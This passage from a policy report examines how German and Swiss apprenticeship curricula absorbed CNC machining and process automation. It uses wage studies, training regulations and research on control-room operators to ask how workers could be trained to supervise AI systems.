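The researchers applied this to 365 updates and about 480,000 workers, whose pay they followed for the first five years after training. Pay in the two groups moved in parallel before the updates. The apprentices' age, sex and previous schooling didn't change noticeably afterwards, so better recruits probably don't explain the gain. The gain was 5.5 percent where exposure to technology was high, according to the paper's summary (5.2 percent in its detailed results), and about 2.2 percent elsewhere.

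The case for a causal effect on earnings rests partly on the curriculum changing overnight while everything else changes gradually. But the first two intakes under a new curriculum earned no more than their predecessors, and the gain appeared only with the third intake and then grew. Salomons and colleagues suggest that grace periods and slow compliance by firms caused the delay. That is plausible, but few updates have a grace period, and a gradual rise in demand for the occupation could produce a similar pattern. Controlling for technology exposure left the result unchanged, which weakens the demand explanation but doesn't rule it out.

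The gain shrinks by about two-thirds when the researchers compare workers within the same firm, so new curricula seem to help people mainly by getting them into better-paying companies. Firms whose main training occupations had a new curriculum also invested 7.3 percent more than similar firms in the first year and 13 percent more in the second. Training regulations can apparently prompt firms to buy equipment, as well as reflect what firms have already bought.

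Older workers earned less than they otherwise would have after the curriculum for their occupation changed. The study followed workers who had been in the occupation full-time for at least five years when the change happened. Five years later, the loss in daily pay was 2.2 percent for those who were 35 to 44 at the time of the change, 3.3 percent for those aged 45 to 54, and 9.7 percent for those aged 55 to 65. The youngest workers in the study had no significant loss, but they changed occupation more often. The loss for the oldest group falls to 7.5 percent after adjusting for technology exposure, and some of it may reflect shorter hours, which the data don't record separately.

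A new regulation covers people about to start an apprenticeship and does not oblige an employer to retrain a 50-year-old operator who qualified under the old one. This matters for AI supervision because existing workers will do most of it at first.

### A request made in January 2027

Suppose the social partners have resolved their disagreements and apply in January 2027 to add AI supervision to an industrial occupation. The table assumes that everyone keeps to the agreed times.

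| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Joint application to the ministry | January 2027 |
| Experts and committees finish the draft | around January 2028 |
| Publication in the Federal Law Gazette | by July 2028 |
| Regulation takes effect | 1 August 2028 |
| First graduates of a three-year apprenticeship | summer 2031 |
| First graduates of a three-and-a-half-year apprenticeship | early 2032 |

Training for many industrial occupations takes three and a half years, so the first apprentices under the new rules would graduate in early 2032, five years after the request. A 15-month grace period would cover the 2028 and 2029 intakes, so a firm that used all of it would produce its first graduates under the new rules in early 2034. If two years of negotiation preceded the request, the process would have begun in January 2025. If the new regulation lasted for the median of 19.5 years, apprentices would still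 be starting under it in 2047.

Faster committees would not necessarily bring new regulations into force sooner, because these take effect on 1 August. A procedure that begins in January 2027 would lead to a start on 1 August 2028 whether it took 8 months or 18. The shorter procedure would give firms and schools more time to prepare, which they need, but nobody would graduate earlier. A two-month overrun on the 18-month procedure would delay the start by a year.

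BDA wants ministries to make more use of short amendments, without a full round of expert meetings, when the social partners agree. For a small change, that could bring the start forward by a year. It would not shorten the apprenticeship, which accounts for 42 of the roughly 60 months.

AI systems change much faster than this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the models' time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly in software. At that pace, the time horizon would double five times in the 18 months from application to publication, an increase by a factor of 32, and almost 17 times in five years, an increase by a factor of about 100,000.

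This illustrates scale and is not a forecast. Nobody knows whether the trend will hold for five more years, and results on software tasks are weak evidence about a controller on a distillation column, which a plant may leave unchanged for a decade once it works. Still, a committee's 2027 list of what AI systems can and cannot do would very likely be wrong on many points by the time the first apprentice qualified.

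A supervisor's duties change more slowly than the systems she supervises, and a curriculum could still use much of what Bainbridge wrote about those duties in 1983. The comparison with METR's figure therefore gives more reason to keep descriptions of current AI systems out of the regulation than to think that a regulation can't work at all.

### Leaving the technology out of the text

German training regulations mostly leave the choice of machines to the firm. BIBB's *Modernising and initiating occupations* explains that they don't make particular methods or technical systems compulsory, and that they state their objectives by function so that the text stays open to new developments.

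Training objectives stay current longer when they describe a function rather than a product. The 2003 curriculum for electronics technicians for automation technology, one of those Salomons and colleagues translated, included the objective "installing and configuring operating systems and applications". That still describes the work, whereas an objective naming the office software of 2003 would have been out of date within a few years. Describing functions also lets firms replace their equipment without asking anyone's permission, and lets small companies take apprentices without buying whatever the largest ones use. The social partners also find it easier to agree on a function than on a product.

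The drawback of broadly worded objectives is that nobody has to teach the new technology. One apprentice could meet the objective "monitor automated processes and respond to deviations" at a plant with a conventional controller from the 1990s, and another could meet it at a plant like Yokkaichi. Both would get the same certificate, so their next employer could not tell from it which one had supervised AI. Examiners couldn't ask about AI either, because some candidates would never have seen any.

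Broad wording also weakens the case for an update. An association that wants a new regulation has to argue that the old one no longer fits, which is difficult when the old text covers almost anything. Some occupations have gone many years without a new regulation even though their tools have changed a good deal. Technical model makers, who build moulds and prototypes, trained under a 2009 regulation until a recent reform that responded partly to computer-aided design and production, according to IG Metall's *Neuordnung der Berufsausbildung im Technischen Modellbau* (2026). Neutral wording also makes regulations a less reliable record of when training in a technology began, because firms may have taught it for years under an objective that doesn't mention it.

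Optional modules can cover some of the specific content. Firms may always teach more than the minimum, and a regulation may include additional qualifications, which apprentices take voluntarily and examiners test separately. BIBB counts 21 occupations with such qualifications, including the metal and electrical occupations, which have had them since 2018. An optional module suits a firm that already uses AI, but it doesn't help an apprentice whose firm buys its first AI system after she qualifies.

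A training objective for AI supervision can be technology-neutral and still demanding if it requires apprentices to handle a failure. An example is "Recognise when an automated system's output is wrong, and bring the process back to a safe state by hand." This wording doesn't mention AI. It would have made sense for a controller in 1985 and would probably still make sense in 2047. An apprentice who has only ever watched a working system would not meet the objective. Because the regulation also sets the examination requirements, the social partners could require every candidate to do this in front of examiners, on whatever system the firm or the examination centre has.

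Employers might well object, since a chemical plant can't let apprentices practise on real faults in a running column. But under the dual system, firms can send apprentices to shared training centres for content they can't provide themselves, and a simulator there could serve many companies at once.

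## How CNC machining entered apprenticeships in Germany and Switzerland

German training regulations usually let firms choose the machines, but the 1987 regulation for machinists required every apprentice to learn to program a CNC (computer numerically controlled) machine, which cuts metal by following a program. Apprentices thus learned to work with equipment that had taken over much of their occupation's manual skill. Social security records show what happened to machinists who qualified shortly before the training changed. Switzerland made the same change in 1998.

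### What a machinist did before and after

Machinists make precision metal parts such as cogs and screws. Until the mid-1980s, German machinists used separate manual machines for drilling, turning and milling, and each apprentice specialised in one of the three. To turn a shaft on a manual lathe, the machinist clamps a steel bar, sets it spinning and moves the cutting tool with hand wheels, stopping to measure before taking a finer cut. The machinist has to feel how deep a cut the steel can take and hear when the tool is getting blunt.

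A CNC machine moves the tool automatically and combines several of these processes. It follows a program, which is a list of short instructions executed in order. Laur-Ernst's *Mit G 00 nach X 40 Z 2* (1985), an early article on CNC training, takes its title from one of these instructions. On a lathe, G 00 moves the tool at full speed without cutting. X 40 Z 2 is the destination, typically a diameter of 40 millimetres and a point 2 millimetres in front of the end of the bar. If the bar is thicker than 40 millimetres, a minus sign before the 2 drives the tool into solid metal at full speed.

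A wrong number in a CNC program spoils every part until somebody notices, unlike a slip on a manual lathe, which spoils only one. *The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change* (Janssen and Mohrenweiser, 2018) describes programming as very complex until the late 1990s, and even slight mistakes could interrupt production or damage the machine. Factories with CNC machines therefore needed people who could write programs and find and correct errors in them. Manual experience still helped, since programmers had to choose speeds and depths of cut that the steel could withstand.

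It was not obvious that machinists would program CNC machines. Engineers in an office could write the programs, leaving machinists to load bars and supervise machines they could not correct. Hildebrandt, in *Im Betrieb überleben mit der neuen Technik*, an account of one operator's experience, warned that separating programming from operating threatened skilled workers even in complex small-batch production, where their long training had seemed irreplaceable.

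### The years before the reform

German factories were buying numerically controlled machines well before apprentices had to learn about them. Dostal and Köstner (1982) reported in *Beschäftigungsveränderungen beim Einsatz numerisch gesteuerter Werkzeugmaschinen* that metalworking firms very often chose such machines when they replaced or added machine tools. The regulation requiring this training came in 1987, and the first machinists trained under it qualified almost four years later.

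Some apprentices learned CNC in the meantime. By 1984, well over 20 training centres in the craft sector had CNC equipment (Delventhal, *CNC-Aus- und Fortbildung im Handwerk*, 1984). A year later, Laur-Ernst observed that more and more training providers had started teaching CNC, in quite different ways. What an apprentice learned therefore depended on the firm.

The delay was understandable. Delventhal found the range of machines, controls, curricula and teaching aids so wide that it was hard to get an overview, and a national curriculum had to suit all of them. BIBB was also revising 42 industrial and 18 craft metal occupations at about the same time, because few metalworkers' jobs would be unaffected by microelectronics (Buschhaus 1985, *Auswirkungen neuer Technologien*). Experts from employers and unions had largely finished the preparatory work for the industrial occupations by the mid-1980s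 (Buschhaus, Gärtner and colleagues, *Neue Berufsstruktur für die industriellen Metallberufe*).

How late the reform came depended on when a firm adopted CNC. Janssen and Mohrenweiser date general adoption in Germany to between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, so the first machinists with the new training arrived roughly when the average factory needed them. A regulation written in 1980 might have taught a generation to use controls that soon became obsolete. The delay hurt firms that had bought the machines early, but it was worse for the apprentices of the early 1980s, who spent three years preparing for a trade that was about to change and mostly learned nothing about the change.

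### What the 1987 regulation required

The reform merged several machining occupations into one and lengthened the apprenticeship from three years to three and a half. Apprentices had to spend at least eight weeks on CNC programming, which covered writing new programs, debugging and changing existing ones, and making parts with them. They also had to work for at least 26 weeks on non-manual machines, where they learned to change and adjust tools and to prepare a machine quickly for a new production run. In the final examination they had to produce a metal part on a CNC machine.

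Eight weeks is just over 4 percent of a three-and-a-half-year apprenticeship, a modest share for programming, the skill that mattered most. The examination probably did more than the eight weeks to make firms teach it properly, because a firm can exaggerate how long its apprentices spent on programming but can't make the part for them in front of outside examiners.

Benner (1985) explained in *Zur Frage der Berücksichtigung neuer Technologien* that small firms could comply without buying a CNC machine, because the rules let them use training centres shared with other firms.

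### How firms responded

Firms could keep training under the old rules until the end of 1989, and in a few metal occupations until the end of 1991. Unions and employers' associations wanted firms to switch in the 1987/88 training year so that training would be uniform. Social Democratic members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, warned in a written question to the government that small and medium-sized firms in particular might not be able to switch that year.

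Only 45 percent of the German apprentice machinists who started in 1987 had contracts under the new curriculum, which included CNC. The share rose to 89 percent in 1988 and 95 percent in 1989. Janssen and Mohrenweiser take the slow start as evidence that most firms had not been teaching CNC thoroughly before, since firms that already did so would have had no reason to wait. But firms may also have waited because the old rules gave them a skilled worker six months sooner.

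Some small firms stopped training for a while. The number of firms producing qualified machinists fell sharply between 1989 and 1991 while their median size rose, and both trends then reversed. The dip occurred partly because the apprenticeship became longer, which delayed graduation, but small firms probably also needed time to find instructors and machines.

The government subsidised training and set up programmes to help firms cooperate. Many firms sent their apprentices to specialised CNC centres or to larger companies with training workshops. Without such centres, the examination requirement could have led small firms to stop training apprentices permanently. Shared simulators for practising how to respond to AI failures would probably need similar public money.

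At the end of 1992, when the first machinists with the new training had been at work for less than two years, BIBB's journal devoted an issue to the reform's problems and the corrections it needed. The issue included a statistical article, *Neue und alte industrielle Metallberufe* (Werner, 1992).

### Who wrote the programs

In the 1990s, 66 percent of German firms programmed their CNC machines in-house, compared with about 8 percent of French and British firms, which mostly paid outside specialists. Janssen and Mohrenweiser take these figures from a 1996 book by the economist Uschi Backes-Gellner and link the gap to apprenticeship.

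In the early 1980s, Arndt Sorge, Malcolm Warner and colleagues compared factories in Britain and West Germany that had installed CNC machines. The German factories tended to leave more of the programming to skilled workers on the shop floor, while the British ones tended to give it to a separate planning office. The 1987 regulation therefore can't have created this difference, though it may have helped preserve it as programs became more complex. German employers already relied on broadly trained machinists and wrote a curriculum that suited them.

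Better training probably also made the machines more productive. In a study of American manufacturers in the late 1990s, cited by Janssen and Mohrenweiser, Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw found that firms with formal CNC training cut setup and running times by about 50 percent more than firms with similar machines but no such training. Some of that advantage may have come from good management, since well-managed firms are more likely to pay for training.

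The difference between the countries matters for AI supervision because people operating the same machine can have very different jobs. A German machinist could often stop the machine, find the faulty line of the program and correct it, while an operator who depended on an outside programmer could only stop the machine and call for help.

### The machinists who qualified before the reform

The regulation applied only to new apprentices. Janssen and Mohrenweiser studied what happened to incumbent workers, who had qualified under the old rules, when people with the new training entered the labour market in 1991.

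Janssen and Mohrenweiser followed 9,075 machinists who had finished their apprenticeships between 1984 and 1989, using social security records up to 2010. For comparison they chose 10,846 mechanics who assembled metal parts and used neither manual machine tools nor CNC. Both groups had trained in the same firms and finished in the same years, and the same union negotiated their pay. The two researchers then applied the difference-in-differences method, as Salomons and colleagues did, with 1991 as the dividing line.

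Before 1991 the two groups earned almost the same. Afterwards the machinists' daily wages still rose, but they were about 3.7 percent lower than they would have been without the change. The loss was about 6 percent for those who had qualified in 1984 and about 2 percent for those who had qualified in 1988 or 1989, perhaps because the later cohorts had more chance to learn CNC on the job. Shortly before the reform, the government had given a few outstanding young machinists scholarships to learn CNC.

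To express the loss as a single number, Janssen and Mohrenweiser estimated the gap in annual earnings, *d*, for each of the 19 years after the new machinists arrived. They discounted later years at 5 percent and added them up:

total loss = *d*₁ + *d*₂/1.05 + *d*₃/1.05² + … + *d*₁₉/1.05¹⁸

They then divided the total by the machinists' average annual earnings just before 1991, which gave a loss of 68 percent of a year's earnings. The paper's summary rounds this to 70 percent. Losing about 5.4 percent of a year's pay in each of the 19 years would give the same total. If years without recorded earnings count as zero, the loss rises to 91 percent, but this may be too high because some of the missing people had become self-employed or civil servants. Lower daily pay alone accounts for 52 percent.

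The German machinists lost much less than workers do in a typical redundancy. In a comparable calculation, American workers laid off en masse lost between 171 and 250 percent of a year's earnings. The Institute for Employment Research, where Janssen works, called the machinists' loss moderate and the effect on unemployment relatively low, according to the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe. Unemployment among the machinists briefly rose by up to two percentage points, then returned to normal.

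Most of the harm came from job changes. Incumbent machinists became about 10 percentage points less likely to stay in the occupation they had trained for. The drop was almost 8 points even among those who stayed with the firm that had trained them, which suggests that many employers kept the worker but gave the machine to somebody else. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, has reported that industrial workers who lose their jobs lose little income if they can find work in the same occupation at a new employer. Many machinists instead stayed with their employer but lost their occupation.

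Incumbent machinists also missed promotions. German machinists normally have to qualify as master craftsmen or technicians before they can become foremen. About 16 percent of the incumbents ever qualified, and the arrival of the new graduates reduced the likelihood of qualifying by almost 5 percentage points.

The study's main weakness is that CNC machines and CNC-trained graduates reached the factories at about the same time, so the machines could have lowered the value of manual skill even without a change in the curriculum. Machinists who qualified after 1991 did not fall behind the assembly mechanics, which shows that the occupation as a whole was not in decline, but not whether the older machinists lost out to younger colleagues or to the machines. The estimate also drops from 3.7 to 1.4 percent when the economists allow each occupation its own wage trend. They argue, reasonably, that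 such a trend absorbs part of an effect that builds up gradually, but the drop still makes the size of the loss less certain than the 68 percent figure suggests.

Under either explanation, the training pipeline had the same gap, because the reform did not retrain people already at work. Most of them were in their twenties in 1991 and had several decades to benefit from a course, yet they did not catch up. Janssen and Mohrenweiser suggest that courses were expensive because they needed specialised centres and a lot of machine time, and that workers with wages and families could not easily take the time. Firms could also hire graduates who already had the skill.

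A rough calculation suggests that retraining would have been worth paying for. Wages during an eight-week programming course would have come to about 15 percent of a year's pay, much less than the 68 percent that the average machinist lost. This leaves out fees and machine time, and apprentices practised for much longer than eight weeks. Some of the loss was also offset, because better-paid jobs that one machinist missed went to another. Even so, the training centres existed and the government was already subsidising them.

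The curriculum changes that Salomons and colleagues studied mainly lowered older workers' pay, but the change to CNC lowered young workers' pay too, perhaps because young workers operated the machines while older colleagues had moved into supervisory jobs. If AI changes the work of junior staff first, being young may protect them less than people expect.

### Switzerland, eleven years later

CNC entered the main Swiss mechanical curricula later than the German ones, despite Switzerland's regular curriculum reviews. The curricula for the two largest occupations, polymechanics and automation mechanics, included it from 1998, and the first graduates with CNC skills qualified in 2002. Cabinet makers followed in 2002 and carpenters in 2014.

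CNC machining entered Swiss apprenticeships late because of when the curricula were updated. Schultheiss and Backes-Gellner (2022), in *Does Updating Education Curricula Accelerate Technology Adoption in the Workplace?*, explain that the curricula for mechanical occupations were updated in the early and mid-1980s, when CNC was at too early a stage to include, and that the next round of updates did not start until the late 1990s. Switzerland now reviews its curricula every five years, which would shorten such a gap considerably, but any fixed cycle can still narrowly miss a new technology.

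The staggered dates let Schultheiss and Backes-Gellner estimate how much a curriculum change speeds up the use of a technology. They collected 4,215 Swiss job advertisements from 1980 to 2019 in occupations that use CNC, computer-aided design or desktop publishing. They counted an advertisement as evidence of use if it mentioned the technology. All three technologies were spreading anyway, so the researchers used patents filed outside Switzerland to estimate how fast each would have spread without a new curriculum. They then checked whether use rose faster than this estimate in the years around each curriculum update, a method called an event study.

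Before the updates, use of the technology was in line with expectations. In the four years after an update, before any apprentice had qualified under it, the share of advertisements mentioning the technology rose by about 10 percentage points more than expected. After the first apprentices qualified, the difference reached 18 points. It averaged 10 to 13 points over the whole period and disappeared after about ten years as other firms caught up.

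About 12 percent of advertisements mentioned the technology in the years before a curriculum update, so a gain of 12 percentage points roughly doubled the share. Before the updates, a doubling had taken four years. Schultheiss and Backes-Gellner therefore conclude that a new curriculum brought the technology into workplaces about four years sooner.

The four-year saving is an average across three very different technologies, and CNC had the smallest effect. Its share rose by about 10 points, against 38 for computer-aided design and 33 for desktop publishing, so the saving for CNC alone may have been shorter. Advertisements are also an imperfect measure, because employers may start mentioning a skill because applicants now have a certificate in it, or stop once everyone has it. Imports of CNC machinery, which the study used as a check, began to rise steadily in Switzerland after 1998 but not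 in Britain or the United States. This fits the study's account, although national import figures can rise for many reasons.

The early gain is the more interesting result for designing a training pipeline, because it came before the new graduates did. Swiss curriculum updates come with courses for instructors and courses shared by several firms, where apprentices use machines their own firm may not have. The researchers think that apprentices and instructors brought what they learned back to their firms, and that firms also learned from a new curriculum that the industry was about to change. Small and medium-sized firms without patents seemed to gain most, though the difference was only weakly significant.

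A new curriculum for AI supervisors might encourage firms to install AI systems sooner, but that would not necessarily make their use safer. Earlier installation is welcome if a firm's staff can already handle failures. But if the sequence is the same as in Switzerland, some of the increase in use would come before the first trained supervisors qualified.

### When the software became easier

The German curriculum taught apprentices to write and run CNC programs, which better software and three-dimensional design programs had made simpler by the late 1990s and early 2000s. An apprentice who qualified in 1991 therefore had some four decades of work ahead, but the most demanding part of the training was at its most valuable for roughly the first decade.

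The training is still useful, because someone who has written programs by hand can recognise a bad one produced by software. But the eight weeks of programming made sense because of how hard programming was in 1987, and no committee could have known how long that would last. German machinists now train under the *Verordnung über die Berufsausbildung Zerspanungsmechaniker/Zerspanungsmechanikerin* (2018), a 2007 regulation with later amendments. Naming the technology got CNC into every apprenticeship within about two years, but it also meant that part of the curriculum would become outdated as the technology changed. Function-based objectives avoid this drawback.

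### How far the comparison with AI holds

Janssen and Mohrenweiser expect similar adjustments wherever AI changes the skills that jobs require. This is plausible for careers and institutions. As with CNC, firms will have to find instructors, small firms will lack equipment, and the regulation will not cover people already at work. The comparison is much weaker for the skill itself.

When a part comes out wrong, the machinist can read the CNC program, run it one instruction at a time with the tool clear of the metal, and find the line that sent the tool to the wrong place. Once corrected, the line stays correct. An AI controller like the one at Yokkaichi has no such line. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusted together, and no single number corresponds to opening a valve too far. An operator who sees a strange valve movement can't look up the reason, and correcting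 it usually requires the supplier to retrain the system, which may change its behaviour elsewhere.

The difference between a CNC program and a trained network is that people can't usefully read the network. A network can also be fixed, since a supplier can freeze it after training, and a frozen controller can respond the same way every time it gets the same readings. A fault that appears in testing can then be reproduced, and a supervisor can learn to recognise the conditions in which it occurs.

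Machinists can also measure a finished part against the drawing, a check that doesn't depend on the program that made the part. Many AI supervisors have no such check. A control-room operator has one when separate instruments measure the product, but a recruiter using an AI ranking has nothing to measure. Supervisors in such jobs need to learn where to find an independent check, and employers need to provide one.

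Programming also gave German machinists control over what the machine did, because they or a colleague had written its instructions. Most AI supervisors will instead resemble the operators whose firms paid outsiders to program their machines, because they will watch a system that somebody else built and that they can stop but not repair. Research on how well those operators caught faults would be more relevant to AI supervision than the success of German apprenticeships.

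The comparison works best where an AI system writes something that a person can read. If a language model writes the CNC program, the machinist can check it with the skills that the 1987 regulation taught, by reading it, running it slowly and measuring the first part. It is hard to know whether machinists will still learn to read programs well once software writes nearly all of them. Where an AI system controls a process directly, the skill to teach is closer to that of a chemical plant operator, who must infer from instruments what an automatic controller is doing.

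## Process automation and the training of control-room operators

Chemical plant operators have worked with automatic controllers for about seventy years, and their job is closer to AI supervision than a machinist's is. A machinist starts a program, waits for the part and measures it. An operator on a continuous process, in which raw materials flow in and products flow out around the clock, takes over a plant that is already running and hands it to the next shift still running. She may change almost nothing during her shift, and she matters most on the few occasions when the controls can't handle a problem.

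### From the valve to the screen

In 1920 BASF made ammonia in a long row of reactors, which workers controlled mostly by hand with few instruments. They still worked mostly by hand in 1940, but by 1965 a single huge reactor had replaced the row, and a small crew ran a largely automatic plant by remote control. *Die Aus- und Fortbildung von Mitarbeitern* (Wegner, 1979), an article on training at BASF, also compares two ethylene plants on one site. In 1955 a crew of 60 in four shifts ran a plant with a capacity of 6,000 tonnes a year. The plant that opened in 1972 had a crew of the same size and 75 times the capacity.

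*Technik und Erfahrung* (Böhle and Rose, 1992) describes how process control moved from the plant floor to the screen. At first, operators walked between gauges and valves spread around the plant. From about 1950, engineers could transmit readings over a distance and moved some of the instruments onto panels, which many firms later put in a separate room. Each automatic controller of that period could only hold a single quantity steady while the plant ran normally, so operators had to start the plant up, shut it down and coordinate the controllers. In the 1980s screens replaced the panels, and operators who had been able to see many readings at once had to call them up one after another.

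A basic controller works by a rule that an operator can learn. Suppose it regulates the temperature of a distillation column by opening and closing a steam valve. In the simplest design the valve opening is

opening = normal opening + *K* × (target − reading)

where *K* sets how strongly the controller reacts. If the normal opening is 50 percent and *K* is 2 percentage points per degree, a reading 3 degrees below target opens the valve to 56 percent. Industrial controllers add further terms, but an operator still gets to know roughly what each one will do.

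If the thermometer develops a fault and reads 3 degrees too low, the controller adds steam to a column that was already hot enough. The displayed temperature climbs back towards its target while the real temperature rises above it. Nothing looks wrong unless the operator compares the reading with something else, such as the pressure or a sample of the product. Böhle and Rose list comparing data to find faulty sensors among the reasons the job demands constant attention.

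A person supervising AI at a plant like Yokkaichi can face the same fault but has no simple rule for what the valves should be doing. Experience with conventional control rooms is therefore good evidence about how operators monitor a plant and diagnose faults, but weaker evidence about how well they can learn to predict the controller.

### How German training followed

For decades BASF simply showed new production workers what to do. This stopped being enough in the mid-1950s, as plants became larger, more automatic and more complicated to run. In 1958 the government recognised the occupation of skilled chemical worker (*Chemiefacharbeiter*). Its curriculum thoroughly covered operations such as distilling, filtering and drying, but on automatic control it had little more than a phrase about handling regulators and control apparatus. Wegner thought the wording showed some uncertainty about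 where the technology was heading. The same curriculum was in principle still valid in 1979, when process computers had existed for well over ten years.

The occupation also grew slowly. BASF did not begin training for it until 1968, and for several years struggled to find the 12 to 15 apprentices it needed for one group. West Germany had 594 apprentices in the occupation in 1965 and about 2,800 in 1978.

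BASF did much more for its existing workers than most metalworking firms later did for machinists who had qualified before CNC entered the curriculum. From 1968, adults working in production could stay in their jobs while taking a course of about 800 hours over some 18 months, with essentially the same content and examination as the apprenticeship. About 1,000 had passed by 1979, with better average marks than the young apprentices. Wegner worked for BASF and had reason to present the courses favourably, but the numbers show that a large employer could retrain shift workers on this scale.

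In 1970 BASF added a course for experienced skilled workers, because many continuous plants needed people who knew more than the national curriculum covered, including part of what a foreman knew. The course took about 450 hours and led to the title of *Operateur*. It covered process engineering, measurement and control at a higher level, and leading a team. Examinations were internal until the local chamber of industry and commerce adopted rules for them in 1975. Nearly 300 people had passed by 1979.

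The skilled chemical worker then became the *Chemikant*, or chemical plant operator. The name was already familiar in 1989, when the careers magazine Abi published *Chemikant* (1989). In August 2001, a new training regulation from the economics ministry (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie, 2001) replaced the one from December 1993. BIBB's project to draft it ran from late 1999 to early 2001 (Reymers, *Neuordnung der Ausbildungsberufe Chemikant/Chemikantin und Pharmakant/Pharmakantin*). The next regulation took effect in August 2009. These intervals of about eight years are short for Germany, where training regulations typically last about twenty.

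Under the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie's *Verordnung über die Berufsausbildung zum Chemikanten/zur Chemikantin* (2009), training takes three and a half years, or 182 weeks including vocational school and holidays. The parts most directly related to automatic control are listed below with their recommended number of weeks.

| Part of the training | Weeks | Main content |
|---|---|---|
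| Measuring | 14 | Measuring pressure, flow, level and temperature; the parts of a control loop |
| Control technology | 12 | Operating a plant through its control system; narrowing down faults with circuit diagrams; checking and adjusting controllers |
| Running plants | 6 | Starting up, running and shutting down a plant according to its operating instructions |
| Optimising production | 8 | Improving how a plant runs; detecting disturbances, taking action and helping specialists to remedy them |
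| Automation technology (optional) | 10 | Entering and testing control programs; narrowing down faults; tuning control loops |

The four compulsory parts total 40 weeks, just over a fifth of the apprenticeship. That is far more than the eight weeks of programming that machinists got in 1987, as expected in an occupation whose main tool is the control system.

The phrase about helping specialists reflects a division of labour in which operators run the process and electronics technicians install, program and repair the controls. The process-control electronics technician (*Prozessleitelektroniker*) was the specialist for such plants until the electrical occupations were reformed. Weißmann, Borch and Wasiljew's *Neuordnung der Industriellen Elektroberufe* lists a review of that occupation among the tasks of a BIBB project that ran from spring 2002 to autumn 2003. The electronics technician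 for automation technology, one of the new occupations, took over most of its work. BIBB's reasons for the reform were that every workplace used information technology and that skilled work involved whole systems instead of single devices. IHK's *Elektroniker für Automatisierungstechnik/Elektronikerin für Automatisierungstechnik* (2018) contains the later regulation for automation technology, which dates from 2007 and includes amendments up to June 2018.

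This division causes problems when something goes wrong at night. The operator knows how the column should behave and the technician knows how the controller works, but the fault may lie between the column and the controller, as with the thermometer that read 3 degrees low. Each has to know enough of the other's subject to describe the problem. Wegner similarly said that a skilled chemical worker needn't repair a pump but should be able to tell the maintenance workshop where to look.

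In March 1998 the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft (1998) recognised the mechatronics technician, an occupation that combines some of these skills. The three-and-a-half-year apprenticeship covers mechanical, electrical and computer work, so that one person can assemble an automated machine, test its controls and trace a fault from the software to a worn bearing. Mechatronics technicians mostly work on production lines and machinery. Böhle and Rose had found a few years earlier that the people in the control rooms of automated factories, such as car plants, tended to be maintenance workers, whereas in chemical plants they were operators. The new occupation therefore suited monitoring in factories quite well, since the person who noticed a fault could often repair it. But a mechatronics technician learns much less than a chemical plant operator about what happens inside a reactor.

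### Knowledge gained by experience

In *Das Ende der Arbeitsteilung?* (1984), the sociologists Horst Kern and Michael Schumann studied the chemical industry alongside car making and machine building. Control-room work was physically light and fairly attractive compared with an assembly line, but Böhle and Rose quote their description of a new kind of strain. Operators were responsible for errors that could injure people, and their work switched without warning between extremes. During a fault, start-up or shutdown they faced more signals than they could easily absorb, while in normal running they had to stay alert with almost nothing to look at. This is the vigilance problem Bainbridge described, and it suggests that training has to prepare people for the switch as well as for each state.

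Böhle and Rose studied what operators know. They visited eight firms in seven industries, including chemicals, oil refining, power supply, steel and food, and examined twelve control rooms with screens and two older ones with panels. They interviewed managers and workers, led group discussions, watched operators at work and in most cases filmed them.

Researchers found that system designers assumed engineers could specify every relevant condition of a process in advance, so that operators only had to watch for deviations and follow rules. Managers and workers in the plants disagreed. Crude oil varied in quality between fields, milk varied between seasons, and several minor faults could combine in a way nobody had seen before. One interviewee said the last 10 percent of cases had the most impact, because so many things happened at once that staff had to work out a new solution, sometimes with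 part of the plant stopped.

Operators in these cases worked in two ways. What Böhle calls objectifying action relies on measured values, explicit rules and step-by-step analysis. Subjectifying action, a concept developed in the earlier study *Vom Handrad zum Bildschirm* ("From Handwheel to Screen"), relies on the senses and on a feel for how a particular plant behaves. For example, an operator who has often stood next to a certain pump might take a slight wobble in its flow reading as a sign that it is about to block, although the value is still within its limits. Böhle and Rose argued that operators needed both ways of working and that control rooms made subjectifying action harder. Most of the rooms they saw had no view of the plant, and in some of those with windows the curtains were drawn.

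Operators estimated that mastering a plant takes three to five years, but they needed only weeks to learn the terminals. A firm that judges its training by whether staff can use the screens is therefore measuring the skill that is quicker to learn.

*In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), by Shoshana Zuboff, is based partly on research in American pulp and paper mills. Operators there had judged pulp by its look, smell and feel, but computerisation moved them into control rooms where they saw only numbers. Zuboff called the old abilities action-centred skills, and she called the ability to reason about a process from abstract data intellective skill. She wanted firms to invest heavily in intellective skill, since operators without it would depend on a system they could not question.

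Zuboff and Böhle agree that control rooms took away operators' physical contact with the plant, but they differ on how to make up for the loss. Zuboff's view implies that operators mainly need theory and practice in reasoning with data, while Böhle's implies that they also need years of physical contact with the plant, which theory cannot replace. This matters for AI supervisors, many of whom will have seen the work only through a screen.

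A more recent study gives some support to both. *Digitized Industrial Work* (Baethge-Kinsky, 2020) reports on ten German firms, mostly visited in 2017, two of them chemical producers. One chemical producer had added advanced process control, software that regulates many parts of a continuous process together. The operators' tasks hardly changed. They still had to notice when the process was getting out of control, by relating the data on the screen to what the plant was really doing. Each operator chose the readings that, in their experience, best showed a given process. At the other chemical producer, a worker who had spent ten years in production without knowing the theory had recently started a chemical engineering course, and found it a great advantage to be acquiring both theory and practical experience.

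All of this evidence comes from interviews and observation. Operators have an interest in stressing the value of experience that only they possess, and none of these studies measured whether experienced operators caught more faults than newcomers. Böhle and Rose also report a story from one plant about a university graduate who found it so hard to gain the necessary experience that he left for another job, but his colleagues told it with some malice, and it proves little. Still, practitioners in very different industries gave similar accounts over three decades. In Baethge-Kinsky's study, the firms that put semi-skilled workers into digitised jobs had to retrain or move them when the work proved too demanding, although these firms made machinery rather than chemicals.

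The chemical company Wacker set out to teach its apprentices a feel for the plant. In a government-funded pilot from 1996 to 2000, they kept learning diaries, discussed their experiences with instructors and did exercises in using their senses, beginning in the first year. *Hightech-Gespür* (Bauer, Böhle and colleagues, 2006) describes the method and what instructors and apprentices thought of it. The idea is attractive because it might shorten the three to five years, but the participants' impressions can't establish whether graduates noticed trouble any sooner.

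### Rotation between the plant and the control room

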